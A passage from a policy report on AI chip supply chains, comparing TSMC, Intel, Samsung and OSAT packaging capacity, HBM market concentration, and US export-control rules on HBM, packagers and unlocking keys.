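EMIB suits very large packages because their size no longer depends on how many interposers fit on a round wafer. TrendForce's *AI Boom Drives Demand for Ultra-Large Packaging* (2025) reports that some cloud companies were considering switching to it for this reason. Intel has used EMIB to join HBM to its own chips since the late 2010s, so the basic method works. It is less certain that Intel can make much larger packages for outside customers, in volume and with few failures. TrendForce's *advanced packaging market trends* mentions reports that EMIB-T's yield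 has improved significantly, and that TSMC is developing something similar.

Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* puts Intel's 2025 foundry revenue from external customers at $307 million, mainly for advanced packaging. TSMC's revenue that year was $122.4 billion, and Statementdog's transcript of TSMC's fourth-quarter 2025 call puts advanced packaging at slightly over 10 per cent of it. TSMC earned about 40 times as much from packaging as Intel earned from all its outside foundry customers, though TSMC's figure includes packages without HBM. In November 2026 Intel announced a wider collaboration with Microsoft that includes advanced packaging. Microsoft is an important customer, but the announcement does not show that Intel is packaging accelerators for it in large numbers.

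Samsung offers a silicon-interposer package called I-Cube. It used I-Cube for Baidu's first Kunlun AI chip, which entered production around 2020, and the South Korean designer Rebellions has since chosen it for an accelerator with HBM3E. These customers are far smaller than Nvidia. Samsung matters to enforcement despite its smaller volumes because it can make the logic die, the HBM and the package itself, so it could build an entire accelerator without TSMC.

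### ASE, Amkor and TSMC's other partners

Most of the remaining candidates are outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs), which package chips that other companies make. The largest is ASE of Taiwan, which owns another big packager, SPIL. Amkor, an American company with large plants in Asia, is the second largest.

In 2015 ASE packaged AMD's Fiji, the first GPU with HBM, on silicon interposers from UMC, a Taiwanese foundry that does not make leading-edge logic. TSMC became dominant later, as accelerators got larger and Nvidia's orders multiplied. The OSATs therefore already have a process to start from, but they have to scale it up and adapt it to much larger packages.

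TSMC sends much of its on-substrate work to ASE and SPIL, and outsourced assembly and test (OSAT) companies are adding advanced packaging capacity. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) described this expansion in July. Investors' estimates relayed by TrendForce put the OSAT partners' new capacity at 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, on top of TSMC's 120,000 to 140,000. That would give TSMC between 67 and 74 per cent of the total. The estimates do not divide the OSAT capacity by company. Some of that capacity may serve orders that TSMC has passed on, so TSMC's influence could be greater than its share of capacity.

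Nvidia and the large cloud companies have also turned to Amkor and UMC, according to AsiaAI.FYI. UMC can supply interposers and Amkor can assemble packages, so together they can cover most of the steps in CoWoS. When Amkor broke ground on an Arizona plant in October 2025, it planned to start production there in early 2028, so it will add little American capacity before then. TSMC may have found another company to help it, apparently the US foundry GlobalFoundries, according to SETN's *TSMC's Q3 Revenue Reaches Another High* (2026).

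TSMC's own packaging is still concentrated in Taiwan, where Tom's Hardware counts 11 advanced packaging facilities. In July 2026, TSMC announced another $100 billion for logic factories and advanced packaging plants in Arizona, but Wei declined to give a firm schedule. Until those packaging plants or Amkor's are running, many logic dies from Arizona will have to go to Asia for packaging. Packaging done in the United States would be easier for the US government to inspect, but a plant owned by TSMC would not add an independent supplier.

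### Why packaging is easier to enter than leading-edge logic

A silicon interposer needs wires around a micrometre wide, which chip makers could produce decades ago. The work does not need extreme ultraviolet lithography, the expensive technique used to make the most advanced logic dies. Many packaging tools are also available within a year. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, gives lead times of at least seven to nine months.

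Packaging also takes much less capital than making advanced logic chips. TSMC allocated 70 to 80 per cent of its 2026 capital budget of $60–64 billion to advanced logic processes, and 10 to 20 per cent to advanced packaging, testing, mask making and other items combined. It therefore budgeted at most about $13 billion for packaging in a year when its packaging capacity nearly doubled.

TSMC bought a display factory in Tainan from Innolux in August 2024 and converted it into a packaging plant. The plant's CoWoS capacity should exceed 40,000 wafers a month by late 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. That is about as much as all of TSMC had in 2024.

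The faster building time is easy to exaggerate, however. Wei has said that leading-edge logic takes more than five years, but that included developing a new technology. TSMC can build quickly when it already knows the process. In October 2026 it announced an additional 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, with production planned for the first half of 2028, less than two years later. A newcomer would find packaging easier than leading-edge logic mainly because it would have less technology to develop and could buy more of the tools.

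Yield is still a serious barrier. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) puts TSMC's yield above 98 per cent. If failed packages cannot be repaired, 1,000 attempts at a 98 per cent yield waste 20 sets of logic dies and, with eight stacks in each package, 160 stacks of HBM. A newcomer with a 90 per cent yield would waste 100 sets and 800 stacks. Its packaging might be cheap, but its customers would risk losing expensive, scarce components.

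Large packages are especially difficult to make because silicon, copper and resin expand by different amounts when heated, which can warp the package and break joints or leave some open. Switching packagers also takes time, since engineers design the logic die's contacts around a particular packaging method. A chip designer can't send dies laid out for CoWoS-L to an EMIB line, so it usually has to wait for its next product to switch, then test the new package thoroughly before selling it. Testing machines are also in short supply, according to Wei.

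A switch from round wafers to square panels could give other companies a chance to take on this work. TSMC plans to make the switch with a process called CoPoS (chip-on-panel-on-substrate). Each panel is 310 millimetres on each side and has 36 per cent more area than a 300-millimetre wafer, with less waste at the edges. TrendForce expects pilot production in 2027 and mass production in the second half of 2028. TrendForce's *FOPLP Heats Up* (2025) reports that ASE and the Taiwanese packager Powertech are also investing in panels. But if mass production starts that late, panels will have little effect on who packages accelerators before 2029.

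### Will TSMC still control packaging in 2028?

TSMC will probably remain the largest packager of accelerators through 2028. If it reaches 260,000 wafers a month and the OSATs double their expected 2026 capacity, its share will stay at around 70 per cent. Even if the OSATs quadruple theirs, TSMC will have slightly more than half, not counting Intel and Samsung. Its share of the largest packages should be higher, because rivals have not yet matched it in these and CoWoS-L will probably still be the standard choice.

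However, TSMC has only a limited commercial reason to keep rivals out. It earns most of its money from wafers, and a customer that can't get its logic dies packaged may buy fewer wafers. Wei told analysts in July that he welcomed Intel's competition for this reason. He also rejected the idea that a rival's success in packaging would lead to success in logic, saying that wafer manufacturing and packaging are different. His position could harden if the shortage ended and TSMC had idle packaging lines, but the planned expansion suggests he does not expect that soon.

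The smaller suppliers matter to a government even if TSMC keeps most of the market. A line that could process 1,000 wafers a month would have less than 1 per cent of TSMC's expected capacity at the end of 2026. With a dozen five-reticle packages per wafer, it could still assemble about 144,000 accelerators a year before losses, if it had the logic dies and HBM. A rule that applied only to TSMC would cover most accelerators in 2028, but it would also have to cover Intel, Samsung, ASE and Amkor to close the main alternatives outside China.

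## Are memory and packaging narrower chokepoints than logic fabrication?

TSMC dominates both advanced packaging and the fabrication of leading-edge logic dies. A government that moved a check from TSMC's logic factories to its packaging lines would still be dealing with the same company, but the check would affect fewer other products. The logic factories also make processors for phones, PCs and servers, while most CoWoS packages and most HBM stacks go into AI accelerators.

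### How Epoch AI estimates the shares

Chip makers do not publish how much of each component goes into accelerators. Epoch AI therefore estimates the amount that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used and divides it by world supply.

It starts with chip sales. Nvidia reports revenue for whole divisions, so Epoch AI divides the revenue by estimated prices to get the number of chips of each model, then adds chips that Nvidia had made but not yet sold. It converts the total into components using each model's specifications. For packaging, the formula in Epoch AI's methodology is:

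CoWoS wafers used = chips made ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

If a wafer holds 16 packages and 95 per cent of them work, a million chips need about 66,000 wafers. The logic formula also accounts for dies that fail testing. For HBM, Epoch AI multiplies the gigabytes in each chip by an estimated price per gigabyte.

Epoch AI estimates the supply of each component differently. For logic, it divides TSMC's revenue from its 3- and 5-nanometre (nm) processes, which leading accelerators used in 2025, by estimated wafer prices. It then scales up the result because TSMC has only about 90 per cent of the world's capacity. For CoWoS, it interpolates between analysts' year-end figures, and for HBM, it relies on Micron's estimate of a $35 billion market in 2025.

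Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI gives each one a range and runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which calculates the shares many times, using new random values for the inputs each time. The median result is the headline figure, and the middle 90 per cent of results form the range around it.

Epoch AI first estimated that in 2025 the four designers used over 90 per cent of CoWoS capacity and over 90 per cent of HBM by value, but only about 12 per cent of 3–5 nm wafers. Its later explorer gives their CoWoS share as about 87 per cent for the year, and the announcement of the explorer gives 80 to 85 per cent for the period after TSMC had expanded. The explorer's figure for their logic share is 10 or 11 per cent, depending on the Epoch AI page.

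The two estimates differ mainly because they count supply over different periods. The first compared 2025's chips with CoWoS capacity from about November 2024 to November 2025, to allow for the delay between packaging and sale. That capacity came to 580,000–625,000 wafers. The explorer compares each chip's components with supply in the quarter when the factories used them. Its figures imply about 640,000 CoWoS wafers for calendar 2025, which is higher because capacity was growing quickly and the later period included more of the growth. The four designers' 87 per cent of that supply is about 557,000 wafers, which would have been 92 per cent of the midpoint of the first estimate's range.

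The same thing happened with logic supply, which the first estimate put at 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, while the explorer's quarterly figures add up to about 3.8 million. A wafer count equal to 12 per cent of the smaller total would be about 10.5 per cent of the larger one.

Other estimates are broadly similar. TrendForce's figures give the four designers 95 per cent of HBM by value in 2025, compared with Epoch AI's 90 per cent. JP Morgan estimates that Broadcom, which works on Google's TPUs, used 96,000 CoWoS wafers that year, while Epoch AI estimates 81,000 for the TPUs alone. Errors of this size could not close the gap between 10 per cent of logic and 87 per cent of packaging.

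A more important limitation is that some of the remaining HBM went to AI accelerator designers other than these four, including Chinese ones that stockpiled it before the US controls of December 2024. AI's share of HBM by value was therefore probably higher than 90 per cent. The four designers also tend to buy the newest and most expensive memory, so their share of stacks could be lower than their share of spending.

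### What a check would touch

If inspectors had examined every 3–5 nm wafer in 2025, only about one in ten would have been for the four designers' accelerators. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four designers combined. Phone processors are also much smaller than accelerator dies, so accelerators made up an even smaller share of dies than of wafers.

A check on every HBM stack would have affected almost nothing but AI, so phone and PC makers would have had little reason to oppose it, and inspectors would have had fewer irrelevant orders to examine. Buyers would also have found it harder to disguise an order. They could claim that advanced logic was for a PC or a network switch, but they could offer few such explanations for a large order of HBM.

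Foundries can already distinguish accelerator designs from other chips, so HBM's narrow market is most useful for rules that cover every unit, such as a register of all stacks and their buyers, because these rules do not require anyone to decide which products count as AI.

### How the shares changed in 2026

AI's share of advanced logic has risen sharply since 2025. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs use a process from TSMC's 5 nm family, but its Rubin GPUs use 3 nm, as do the newest chips from Google and Amazon. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) forecasts that AI will take just under 60 per cent of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. These figures include networking chips and the ordinary processors that work alongside accelerators, which Epoch AI leaves out.

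The 2026 forecast can be roughly compared with Epoch AI's figure for 3 nm and 5 nm together. In the third quarter of 2026, 3 nm brought in 33 per cent of TSMC's wafer revenue and 5 nm 28 per cent, according to Zhang, in *TSMC's Third-Quarter Net Profit Beats Expectations*. At Epoch AI's typical prices of $20,000 and $17,500 a wafer, about half of the combined wafers were 3 nm. If AI took nearly 60 per cent of the 3 nm wafers, it had about 30 per cent of the combined total, even before counting the 5 nm wafers used for Blackwell. The broader definition of AI explains part of the increase from 10 per cent, but probably not most of it.

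By 2027, a check on every 3 nm wafer would mostly affect AI. A check on all leading-edge logic would still affect many phones, because phone makers are moving to TSMC's newer 2 nm process, which accounted for 8 per cent of the company's wafer revenue in the third quarter. Limiting the check to 3 nm would not work for long, since AMD is already using 2 nm for the main computing dies of its MI400 accelerators.

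Advanced packaging is becoming a somewhat broader chokepoint as server processors start to use it. DIGITIMES's *Server CPUs Turn to CoWoS-like Packaging* (2026) reports that TSMC's CoWoS lines are full and that accelerators get priority, so makers of server processors are taking their orders to ASE, SPIL and Amkor, which offer similar packaging. TSMC's lines should continue to serve mainly AI, but a rule covering all packaging of this type would affect a growing number of ordinary server chips.

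A government could exclude most of those server chips from the rule by applying it only to packages that contain HBM. The packager attaches the HBM stacks, so it would know which packages contain them without examining the design of the logic die. The rule would be about as narrow as one on HBM itself, and it would apply when the packager also has the logic die.

### Measuring concentration

Memory and packaging are narrower than logic in the sense that more of their output goes to AI. Whether fewer companies control them is a separate question. Economists often measure this with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of each company's percentage share of the market:

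HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and three companies of equal size score about 3,333. US competition authorities treat a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce it.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, for several parts of the AI supply chain. For HBM, 2025 shares of 57, 22 and 21 per cent give 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174, equivalent to about 2.4 equal-sized companies. For advanced packaging, TSMC's share of about 90 per cent gives between 8,100 and 8,200, depending on how its rivals divide the other 10 per cent.

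Akimitsu does not give a company-level index for leading-edge logic. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90 per cent of the capacity, which implies an index of at least 8,100, the same as for packaging. Epoch AI's range for TSMC's share is 85 to 95 per cent, so the minimum is between 7,225 and 9,025. HBM is therefore the least concentrated of the three stages by this measure, and packaging is not clearly more concentrated than logic.

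Packaging may be less concentrated than logic, depending on which companies count as part of the market. Including the expected 2026 capacity of outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs) lowers TSMC's share to between 67 and 74 per cent and the minimum concentration index to between about 4,500 and 5,500. This broader market is more relevant to enforcement, because an accelerator designer trying to avoid a rule at TSMC would look to OSATs first.

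HBM has also become less concentrated as Samsung has recovered. Park (2026), in *Samsung's Second-Quarter HBM Share Jumps from 21% to 33%*, reports that in the second quarter of 2025 SK Hynix had 64 per cent of the market and Samsung 15. Micron therefore had about 21 per cent, and the index was about 4,760. A year later, SK Hynix had 50 per cent, Samsung 33 and Micron 18, and the index had fallen to about 3,900. Kwon reports that the bank UBS expects Samsung to ship 41 per cent of HBM in 2027, measured by storage capacity, and SK Hynix 39. If Micron ships the rest, the index would be about 3,600, close to the minimum for three companies.

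This decline in the index matters less for enforcement than its size suggests. A government would need all three companies to comply whatever their market shares, because any one of them could supply HBM for a large number of accelerators. The number of governments involved may matter more. If Samsung and SK Hynix are counted as one South Korean bloc, the index for the second quarter of 2026 rises to about 7,200. South Korea and the United States, Micron's home country, could together set rules for nearly all HBM.

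A highly concentrated market does not necessarily make a good chokepoint. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which gives that market the maximum concentration score of 10,000. But chip makers use the same machines for phone processors, accelerators and memory, so a rule on selling the machines could not ensure that a particular accelerator has a licensing mechanism.

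### How the bottleneck moved

The scarcest component limits how many accelerators the industry can make. Packaging was the limit in late 2024, and the four designers used only 64 to 68 per cent of HBM that year, according to Epoch AI. Their share of HBM then rose to about 85 per cent in the first quarter of 2025 and 97 per cent in the fourth, making memory the tighter limit. The 97 per cent figure is less certain than the annual ones because it depends on assumptions about how much memory Nvidia held in stock.

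Newer accelerators need much more memory. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and its B300 has 288. The four designers' demand grew so quickly that it absorbed the supply freed when US controls cut off most Chinese buyers.

Epoch AI estimates that memory also rose from 52 per cent of the four designers' spending on chip components in the first quarter of 2024 to 63 per cent in the fourth quarter of 2025. Packaging fell from 19 to 15 per cent, while logic stayed at 13 to 14 per cent. The rise in memory's share is fairly secure. If only the estimated cost of memory varies, its share ranges from 48 to 56 per cent at the start and from 60 to 67 per cent at the end. The two ranges would overlap only if the estimates for every component were wrong in the least favourable directions at once. Total spending rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, so spending on packaging doubled even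 though its share fell.

At these cost shares, a check that raised the price of HBM by 1 per cent would raise total component costs by 0.63 per cent if designers bought the same amount. The same increase in packaging prices would add 0.15 per cent. Designers could easily absorb either increase. Most of a government's leverage would come from being able to withhold a component, since an accelerator designed for HBM can't be finished without it.

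Supplies of logic wafers, HBM and advanced packaging have all been tight in 2026. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), by the US think tank IFP, reports that TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand for 3 nm wafers was three times capacity, and that all three HBM makers had sold out through 2026. In March, Chiam and colleagues considered logic and memory the main constraints and thought packaging was easing, but by November DIGITIMES was again reporting that CoWoS lines were full. Memory also remains scarce. Park reports that TrendForce expects contract prices for DRAM, including HBM, to rise by 15 to 20 per cent in the fourth quarter.

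Accelerator designers can escape a shortage of logic more easily than a shortage of HBM because they can outbid phone makers for wafers. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the 3 nm wafers intended for smartphones in 2026 would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs. At eight stacks each, those GPUs would also need 5.6 million stacks of HBM. Few companies outside AI buy HBM, so designers have little supply to bid away, and memory makers would have to convert capacity from ordinary DRAM. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM and that the two are now about equally profitable, so memory makers have less reason to switch.

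When memory supply limits production, accelerators that use the same type of stack compete for it. Nvidia's H200 uses six stacks and its more powerful B200 uses eight of the same type, so IFP estimates that making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s. A regulator with reliable records of stacks could monitor such trade-offs, which would be harder to see in wafer orders that also include phone chips.

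### Scoring the three stages

The scores below are judgements about chips made outside China as of late 2026. The last test requires both a reliable count of a stage's output and a way to check for a licensing mechanism.

| Test | Logic fabrication | HBM | Advanced packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Strong: TSMC has about 90% of leading-edge capacity | Strong: three companies make nearly all of it | Medium: TSMC leads, but several other companies can do the work |
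| No easy substitute | Strong: every accelerator needs a logic die, and older processes make slower ones | Medium: ordinary memory works, but much more slowly for many tasks | Medium: Intel's EMIB and CoWoS-like packages are alternatives, though switching takes time |
| Output goes mainly to AI | Weak but improving: about 10% in 2025 and probably at least 30% in 2026 | Strong: four designers took about 90% by value in 2025 | Strong at TSMC, weaker at the OSATs as they take on server processors |
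| Easy to count and check | Medium: the foundry has the design and can look for the mechanism, but has to separate accelerators from other chips | Medium: stacks are easy to count, but the same stack fits accelerators with and without the mechanism | Medium: the packager can count accelerators and has the logic die, but needs the designer's help to test the mechanism |

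## What do US export rules already require at the memory and packaging stages?

Selling HBM to China has required a US export licence since December 2024, even when the stacks are made in South Korea. Since January 2025, packagers have also had a formal role in deciding which advanced logic dies count as controlled AI chips. Both rules require companies to find out who their customers are, and packagers may have to attest to what is in a finished package, but neither rule concerns licensing mechanisms.

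### Which sales of HBM need a licence

The December 2024 rule added paragraph 3A090.c to the Commerce Control List. That paragraph covers memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), every HBM stack then in production exceeded that threshold. Chinese-designed accelerators relied on imported HBM, and BIS wanted to slow China's efforts to produce its own AI chips.

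Whether a sale needs a licence depends on where the stack is going and where the buyer has its headquarters. The restricted destinations are Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. A buyer in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China.

| Destination | Buyer's headquarters | Requirement for HBM sold on its own |
|---|---|---|
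| China | China | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| China | A country not under embargo | Licence, with a presumption of approval |
| A country not under embargo | China | Licence if the seller knows, or has reason to know, who the buyer is; BIS applies its policy for controlled accelerators |
| A country not under embargo | A country not under embargo | No licence under this rule |

A presumption of denial is slightly weaker than a ban. BIS refuses the license unless the applicant persuades it otherwise.

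The December 2024 rule covers South Korean HBM through the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing chips. SK Hynix and Samsung make their memory with US equipment, which is enough to give BIS authority over the stacks. BIS exempted chip-making equipment shipped from certain countries that could impose their own controls, but it made no such exemption for HBM, so a South Korean memory maker needs a US licence to ship from South Korea to China.

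The HBM controls cover fewer countries than the accelerator controls because BIS left HBM out of a licence requirement for advanced chips going to many other countries, including some in the Middle East and Central Asia. BIS also gave exporters until December 31, 2024, four weeks after the rule took effect, to comply with the HBM provisions, which gave Chinese buyers a last chance to stockpile.

### How the density threshold works

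BIS defines memory bandwidth density as follows:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack or package ÷ its area

BIS controls memory stacks by bandwidth density, which is bandwidth per unit of area. A limit on bandwidth alone would have been easy to avoid. If BIS had controlled every stack above 500 gigabytes per second, a memory maker could have sold stacks with half the area and half the bandwidth, and an accelerator designer could have used twice as many. BIS expected this to add little to the cost. Under the density limit, the smaller stacks would still need a licence, because halving both bandwidth and area leaves the density unchanged.

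An original HBM2 stack delivers 256 gigabytes per second and measures about 7.75 by 11.9 millimetres, or 92 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.8. An HBM3E stack delivers about 1,200 gigabytes per second from roughly 121 square millimetres, for a density of about 9.9. Both would still exceed the threshold if these dimensions were slightly off, since the HBM2 stack exceeds it at any area below 128 square millimetres and the HBM3E stack at any area below 600.

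Ordinary memory falls far below the threshold. The DDR5 server module described earlier delivers 51 gigabytes per second, so it would exceed the threshold only if it were smaller than 26 square millimetres. The control also covers memory that does not follow JEDEC's HBM standards, so a maker cannot avoid it by slightly changing the design.

A memory maker could still sell China a deliberately slow stack. A 121-square-millimetre stack could deliver at most 242 gigabytes per second without requiring a licence under 3A090.c, which is less than the first HBM2 stacks delivered in 2016. Eight of them would provide about 1,900 gigabytes per second, compared with 9,600 from eight HBM3E stacks. But the threshold does not limit how much data a stack can hold.

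### When the memory is already inside an accelerator

Paragraph 3A090.c stops applying once a packager has joined the HBM to a processor, if the finished package's main function is processing. BIS then classifies the package by its processor under paragraphs 3A090.a and 3A090.b, which use total processing performance and performance density. Total processing performance combines the chip's arithmetic speed with the length of the numbers it works on, and performance density also accounts for the chip's area.

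BIS reasoned that its existing accelerator controls were sufficient for memory already inside an accelerator. Without this exclusion, an exporter would have had to classify the same product twice, and a network chip with little computing power would have needed a licence because it contained HBM.

HBM remains under 3A090.c when it is permanently attached to a logic die that serves as its control interface, so the base die does not count as a processor for this purpose. Otherwise, memory makers might have argued that HBM4 stacks with base dies from TSMC were already packaged with logic. The distinction could become harder to apply as base dies perform more functions. A base die that schedules reads and writes still mainly controls the memory, but one that also performs a large share of an AI model's calculations might not.

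Because the rules classify a chip containing HBM by its processor, exporters can ship HBM to China without a licence for the memory if the chip's computing power is below the limits. These chips are a possible source of leaked HBM stacks.

Memory bandwidth now also affects how export licenses for finished accelerators are reviewed. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain accelerators going to China. To qualify, an accelerator must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the exporter must meet further conditions. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X are below both limits. An accelerator with eight HBM3E stacks running at full speed would exceed the bandwidth limit by almost half, so it would not qualify regardless of its processing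 performance.

### License Exception HBM

A licence exception allows a company to ship a controlled item without applying for a licence, as long as it meets certain conditions. BIS created one for HBM so that US and allied companies could continue to have less powerful chips packaged in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* sets these conditions:

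- The stack's bandwidth density must be below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre.
- The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or one of a group of allied countries that includes South Korea and Japan, and must not have a Chinese parent.
- The company that designed the finished chip must buy the HBM directly. Sales to distributors do not qualify.
- The exporter must send the stacks straight to the packaging site. The only intermediaries it can use are firms that the site has hired for freight forwarding or customs clearance.
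- The packaging cannot take place at a facility in China that also produces advanced-node chips, BIS's term for the more advanced kinds of logic and memory.
- The finished chip must stay below the performance thresholds for controlled accelerators, with a narrow exception for work that a separate temporary licence permits.

The density limit restricts the exception to very old memory. An original HBM2 stack qualifies, with a density of about 2.8. The revised HBM2 of 2018 delivers 307 gigabytes per second, so a stack of the same size would have a density of about 3.34 and narrowly exceed the limit. HBM3E has three times the permitted density.

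The checks after shipment depend on who owns the packaging site. If the owner is from the United States or an allied country, the site must confirm in writing that it packaged the HBM and sent the finished chips to the designer named in the transaction. Taiwanese owners count as allied here, although a Taiwanese exporter could not use the exception. The company must keep the confirmation and give BIS a copy on request.

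Any other packaging site must return the finished chips to the company that exported the HBM. Before sending the chips to the designer, the exporter must count the HBM stacks inside them and compare the total with the number it shipped.

Suppose an exporter ships 10,000 HBM stacks for chips that use four each. If it receives 2,470 finished chips, those account for 9,880 stacks, and 1.2 per cent are missing. A discrepancy of more than 1 per cent is a "red flag", which the exporter must resolve before it releases the chips or ships any more HBM to that designer or packaging site. If it cannot, it must report the discrepancy to BIS within 60 days of discovering it. The report gives the shipping date, the quantities sent and returned, the designer, the packaging site, the end use and the steps taken to find an explanation.

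The 1 per cent tolerance is strict by industry standards. Even TSMC, whose CoWoS yield is just over 98 per cent, could lose nearly 2 per cent of its stacks in failed packages. An honest packaging site would therefore often exceed the tolerance if the exporter counted only working chips. To resolve the discrepancy, the exporter would probably need to see the scrap, or at least reliable records of it. BIS expected only ten discrepancy reports a year, which suggests it thought companies would explain most losses themselves or that few would use the exception.

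This procedure is the closest that current US rules come to tracking HBM from the memory maker to the finished chip. It works because one company knows how many stacks went out and can inspect what came back. But it covers only obsolete memory, and the exporter checks for missing stacks and excessive performance, not for any particular security feature.

### Limits on making HBM and other advanced DRAM

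The December 2024 rule also restricted the tools for making through-silicon vias, the vertical connections in an HBM stack, because the licence requirement for HBM would achieve little if Chinese companies could easily make their own. The Bureau of Industry and Security added a control on tools that etch holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres a minute and with less than 2 per cent variation. In the same rule, the bureau explained an existing control on tools that remove silicon from the back of the wafer to expose the vias.

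These controls also apply to packaging, because silicon interposers need similar vias. BIS set the depth-to-width ratio to cover advanced packaging but not older processes.

BIS also changed its definition of advanced DRAM, which it uses to decide which memory factories face restrictions on US equipment and on help from US citizens and companies. The old definition was based on circuit size, so gains from stacking did not count. The new one is based on memory density, which is a stack's capacity divided by its footprint. An 8-gigabyte HBM2 stack holds 64 gigabits on about 92 square millimetres, or 0.7 gigabits per square millimetre, well above the limit of 0.288 that BIS set in December 2024.

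Six weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lowered the density limit to 0.20. BIS had based its first limit on an industry roadmap, then found that the roadmap did not match the memory factories were producing. The revised definition also covers any DRAM die with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias, which makes it harder for a factory to avoid the restrictions by producing lower-density HBM dies.

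### Keys that unlock hardware

The clause on software keys is the part of the December 2024 rule most directly related to operating licences. If hardware needs an export licence for a given customer, so does the key that unlocks it.

Sending a renewal key for an accelerator can require an export licence even when the original sale did not. For example, a company might buy accelerators without needing a licence, and BIS might later add it to the Entity List, a register of foreign parties subject to special licence requirements. The supplier would then need an export licence to send the next key. If the original sale required a licence, that licence also covers the keys until it expires, unless its terms exclude them.

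BIS could use existing law to stop a supplier from renewing operating licences for some foreign customers. But export controls generally wouldn't cover a renewal that never crossed a border or changed hands abroad.

The clause does not change BIS's policies on keys that activate dormant features of a product that already works. This exclusion could matter for accelerators that slow down instead of stopping when their operating licence expires. The clause clearly covers a key that such a chip needs to run at all, but a key that restores its full speed could resemble an upgrade. BIS knew that the boundary was unsettled and asked for comments on how it should treat dormant features and other access controls.

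### The foundry rule and the TSMC–Huawei case

The foundry due-diligence rule of January 2025 followed the discovery that TSMC had made logic dies that ended up in Huawei's AI processors. The journalist Alexandra Alper reported that TSMC had made the chips for Sophgo, a Chinese designer. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* quotes a congressional letter that describes Sophgo as a front company and puts the number of dies in the millions.

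Since October 2023, BIS had told foundries to treat a product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors as a red flag that it might exceed the agency's performance limits. But BIS found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed those limits. A customer could order dies with just under 50 billion transistors each and pay another company to package them into something more powerful. Foundries could not always check for this, because some contracts prevented them from analysing a customer's design files, and the files were hard to interpret.

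The new rule puts the burden on the foundry or packager. It starts from the presumption that an advanced logic die is a controlled AI chip for data centres. The presumption covers dies made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or anything more advanced, including those for phones and PCs. As adopted in January 2025, the rule gave companies three ways to overcome it:

1. The die comes from an approved or authorised designer. BIS has vetted approved designers. Authorised designers have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries, have no Chinese parent, and agree to give the foundry information that it passes on to BIS.
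2. The foundry packages the die itself, outside China and the other restricted destinations, and attests that the finished package is below a transistor limit.
3. An approved OSAT packages the die and makes the same attestation.

BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon and Apple. Their orders make up much of the demand for advanced logic, so most phone and PC processors can avoid the presumption without a transistor count.

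The foundry sends BIS quarterly reports on which chips it sold to authorised designers and how many. It also submits a vetting form for each designer, with questions such as whether a freight forwarder is listed as the final destination or whether anyone seems to be paying too much. The foundry has to investigate any suspicious answer before going ahead.

### What packagers have to confirm

The initial list of approved OSATs contains 24 companies. It includes ASE and Amkor, as well as TSMC, Samsung, Intel, UMC and GlobalFoundries, which also do other work besides packaging. Chinese packagers are not eligible. BIS considered each company's record of complying with export controls, among other things, and can remove a company from the list.

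The packager's attestation is based on an approximate transistor count. The packager multiplies each die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adds the results for all the dies in the package. The total must be below 30 billion.

If a foundry's process fits 100 million transistors into a square millimetre, a die of 250 square millimetres counts as 25 billion transistors, which is below the limit, but a package with two of these dies counts as 50 billion. A foundry that sells loose dies can't tell how many the customer will combine, but the packager can, so BIS accepts the packager's statement as evidence.

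From 2027, the transistor limit also depends on whether the package contains HBM. A package without HBM can have up to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and up to 40 billion from 2029, while one with HBM must stay below 30 billion. This lets ordinary processors add transistors as manufacturing improves without raising the limit for accelerators. The packager can easily confirm whether HBM is present.

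The rule depends on facts that companies can establish without understanding the design or testing what the finished chip does. The foundry knows which process it used, and the packager knows the size and number of the dies. A dishonest packager could still lie, and the rule relies mainly on vetting and the threat of losing approval to prevent that.

### Doubts about the foundry rule

The foundry rule has been in force since January 2025, but its practical effect became uncertain within months. In May 2025, BIS said it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide licensing requirements for AI chips, and it stopped enforcing that rule without formally removing it. Tom's Hardware reports that the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the foundry rule. Alper reports that the announcement concerned a different regulation, to which the foundry rule refers,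 and Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) supports Alper's account.

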